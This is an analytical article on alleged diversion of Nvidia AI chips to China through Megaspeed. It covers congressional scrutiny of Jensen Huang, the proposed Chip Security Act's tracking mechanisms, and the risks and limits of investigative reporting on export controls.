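On 17 November, 15 national-security and AI specialists asked the attorney general, Todd Blanche, to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence of diversion, or had "deliberately blinded itself", according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). That wording matches the export rules' test of wilful blindness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the letter. The signatories included David Buckley, a former CIA inspector general, and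 Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticised Jensen Huang's testimony.

Nvidia's board announced a new committee on national security and export controls the same day. The letter is unlikely to have caused the announcement, because large companies rarely set up board committees within hours. Both were probably responses to the previous three weeks of news.

The congressional inquiries have produced more information. House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also plans to demand that Nvidia preserve its records.

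### How Nvidia's position changed

In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips". Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Huang replied that it "was not a lie" and that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

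That reply is narrower than the question Warren raised. Huang could be right about Megaspeed even if his general statement was wrong. The press had already published evidence of diversion by mid-2025, though Nvidia could reasonably have disputed its strength.

Nvidia's account of its relations with Megaspeed has also been questioned. Stanciuc reports that Teter told a White House official that Alice Huang was "not as important" at the company as she had claimed, and that Nvidia had cut it off. The *New York Times* then obtained an internal travel schedule for Jensen Huang's visit to Beijing in July 2025, the month after the sales block. It listed a dinner with Megaspeed and leaders of an Indonesian data-centre company on 16 July, and an hour-long meeting with the "Megaspeed chairwoman" two days later. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (Business Times, 2026),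 which carries the *Times* report, adds that nobody has established whether the meetings took place.

The planned meetings suggest that Nvidia still regarded Megaspeed as a business contact, but they do not show what anyone intended to discuss, which might have been the block itself. The *Times* also reports, citing one person familiar with the visit, that Huang and executives from Alibaba later visited a Malaysian data centre where Megaspeed engineers were working with Blackwell chips. If the account is accurate, some of Megaspeed's newest chips were in Malaysia, as the company had declared, but the visit also raises the question of whether Alibaba was a customer.

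Shipping records show that more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed in the eight months after the planned meetings, according to the *Times*. This figure probably includes the November 2025 imports that Bloomberg had already found.

Huang has announced that Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its chief security officer will report directly to him. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he also told senators that Nvidia had deployed its Fleet Intelligence software and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has promised to share information with the government. None of these steps would let outsiders check Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips.

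### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be physical or built into a chip's hardware or software, and would be meant to show whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

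Commerce would choose the mechanism, and the options differ greatly in strength. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they include inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. A company's statement could be little better than the end-user declarations that smugglers already falsify.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server were in southern Malaysia, that would rule out China, whose nearest province is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because a poor connection can also cause delay. A chip that is switched off sends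 nothing, though a long silence could prompt an inspection.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. Foster's account is believable because Nvidia already has a program that does something similar, though smugglers might be able to defeat it.

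*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, criticises the bill for requiring only "periodic" inspections. A company could move or replace servers before a predictable inspection, whereas the IAEA can inspect nuclear sites at short notice. The objection is a good one because stand-in servers were alleged in the Supermicro case.

As of early December 2026, the bill is not yet law. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators want in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Scott first publicly supported the three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire. If Congress passed the March text this month and Commerce took the full year, the requirement would begin in December 2027, and chips already smuggled to China would remain there.

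### What publication can cost

Reporters normally ask an accused company for comment before they publish, which is fair to the company but also warns it. Moonshot's name was removed from the loan records after Bloomberg's enquiry, perhaps in response to such a warning, though it may have been an innocent correction. Publishing a method can also make it harder to use again. Now that Bloomberg has explained how it traced the Shanghai rack, the next borrower may leave out the serial number.

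Pakistan's buyers may have learned in a similar way, since Taantu's links to its predecessors were harder to see than Odyssey's. That could be a coincidence, or the owners could have become more careful after C4ADS showed how easily it could follow names from one company to the next.

A visit from officials in June 2025 warned Megaspeed before the press did. Anyone wanting to move servers or destroy documents would have had a reason to start then.

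Publishing findings can also lead governments to restrict the sources investigators used. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that China had restricted foreign access to some corporate databases, partly because American think tanks had been using public data in reports on sensitive technology. China could restrict access to its purchase notices too. Each restriction hampers later investigations, including any that might have cleared a suspect.

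Innocent companies may suffer too. The Singapore interior design firm whose address appeared in Swiftdata's records had to answer reporters' questions about a chip scandal it apparently had nothing to do with. Megaspeed has lost its main supplier and its largest landlord, though no court has found that it broke the law. If its chips all turn out to be in Malaysia, the damage to the company will have been very large. A company can appeal its place on the Entity List, but it cannot easily win back customers who left in the meantime.

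Legal threats can stop a publication without anyone testing its accuracy. In August 2025 YouTube temporarily removed the Gamers Nexus film on the chip trade after Bloomberg made a copyright complaint about a short clip. The complaint did not dispute the film's account of smuggling. A company that did object to a report's claims could sue for defamation, and a small research group might withdraw a sound report because it could not afford the legal defense. That risk is another reason to write that a company "may have ties" to China unless documents establish more.

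### Depending on officials who leak

Reporters learned of the Megaspeed transfer and the stalled Commerce cases from current and former officials, most of them unnamed. Such officials often know things that are not in any public record, but they may also want to protect a policy or blame a rival department. Kessler's reply that agents should proceed by the book also came from an unnamed Commerce official, so readers depend on leaks for both the criticism and his defence.

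A nuclear case shows the risk of relying on such sources. In September 2002 the *New York Times* reported, citing unnamed officials, that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Energy Department doubted that the tubes were suitable, and Albright's institute drew attention to the dispute that month. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that the tubes were for conventional rockets. The *Times* had correctly reported what some officials believed but had not independently established what the tubes were for.

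The tube story could be checked against the tubes' dimensions, alloy and coating. Reporters can similarly check some of the Megaspeed claims against shipment records and loan filings. Claims about why officials stopped working on a case are harder to check from outside. The August 2025 emails would show what Teter wrote and how Kessler replied, but not what anyone said by phone.

### Who can act on the findings

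Nuclear investigators can give their findings to the IAEA, which has inspectors and a legal right to visit declared sites in most countries. Its inspectors followed up an opposition group's announcement about Natanz within months. After the Khan network came to light, the agency set up a small unit to study covert nuclear trade. A company that receives a suspicious enquiry can report it to the unit, and the agency can compare it with enquiries made in other countries.

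However, the IAEA cannot help in every nuclear case. It does not inspect the Pakistani and Indian plants that C4ADS studied, so C4ADS had to rely on export-control officials to act. The agency cannot arrest smugglers or impose sanctions. It reports to its member governments, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council. A government can also shut inspectors out, as Iran did when it suspended cooperation in July 2025, after Israel and the US bombed its enrichment sites.

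Chip investigators have no comparable body. No international agency holds declarations of where AI chips are or has the authority to request access to a data centre. Reporters publish and wait for BIS, the Justice Department or a foreign government to act, and any of them may lack the evidence, legal power or will to do so.

BIS also has to both permit and police chip exports. In a letter of 12 November on the website of the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senior Democrats in both houses began an investigation of the H200 sales to China. They wrote that the chips pass through the US for a security review, and that the government collects a 25 per cent tariff before they go on to China. The government therefore earns money from trade that Commerce is supposed to restrict. The Democrats call this an unconstitutional export tax. They also allege that Commerce approved sales to Chinese companies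 that had no physical presence at their listed addresses. Reporters could check that claim by visiting the addresses, as they did with Megaspeed's, though an empty office would again only justify more questions.

Chip investigators have some advantages of their own. A manufacturer can often identify a machine's first buyer within days, as Gigabyte did, and Congress can compel testimony from an American company. But a manufacturer can withhold its customer's name from the public, and a congressional committee chooses which questions to pursue and which answers to release.
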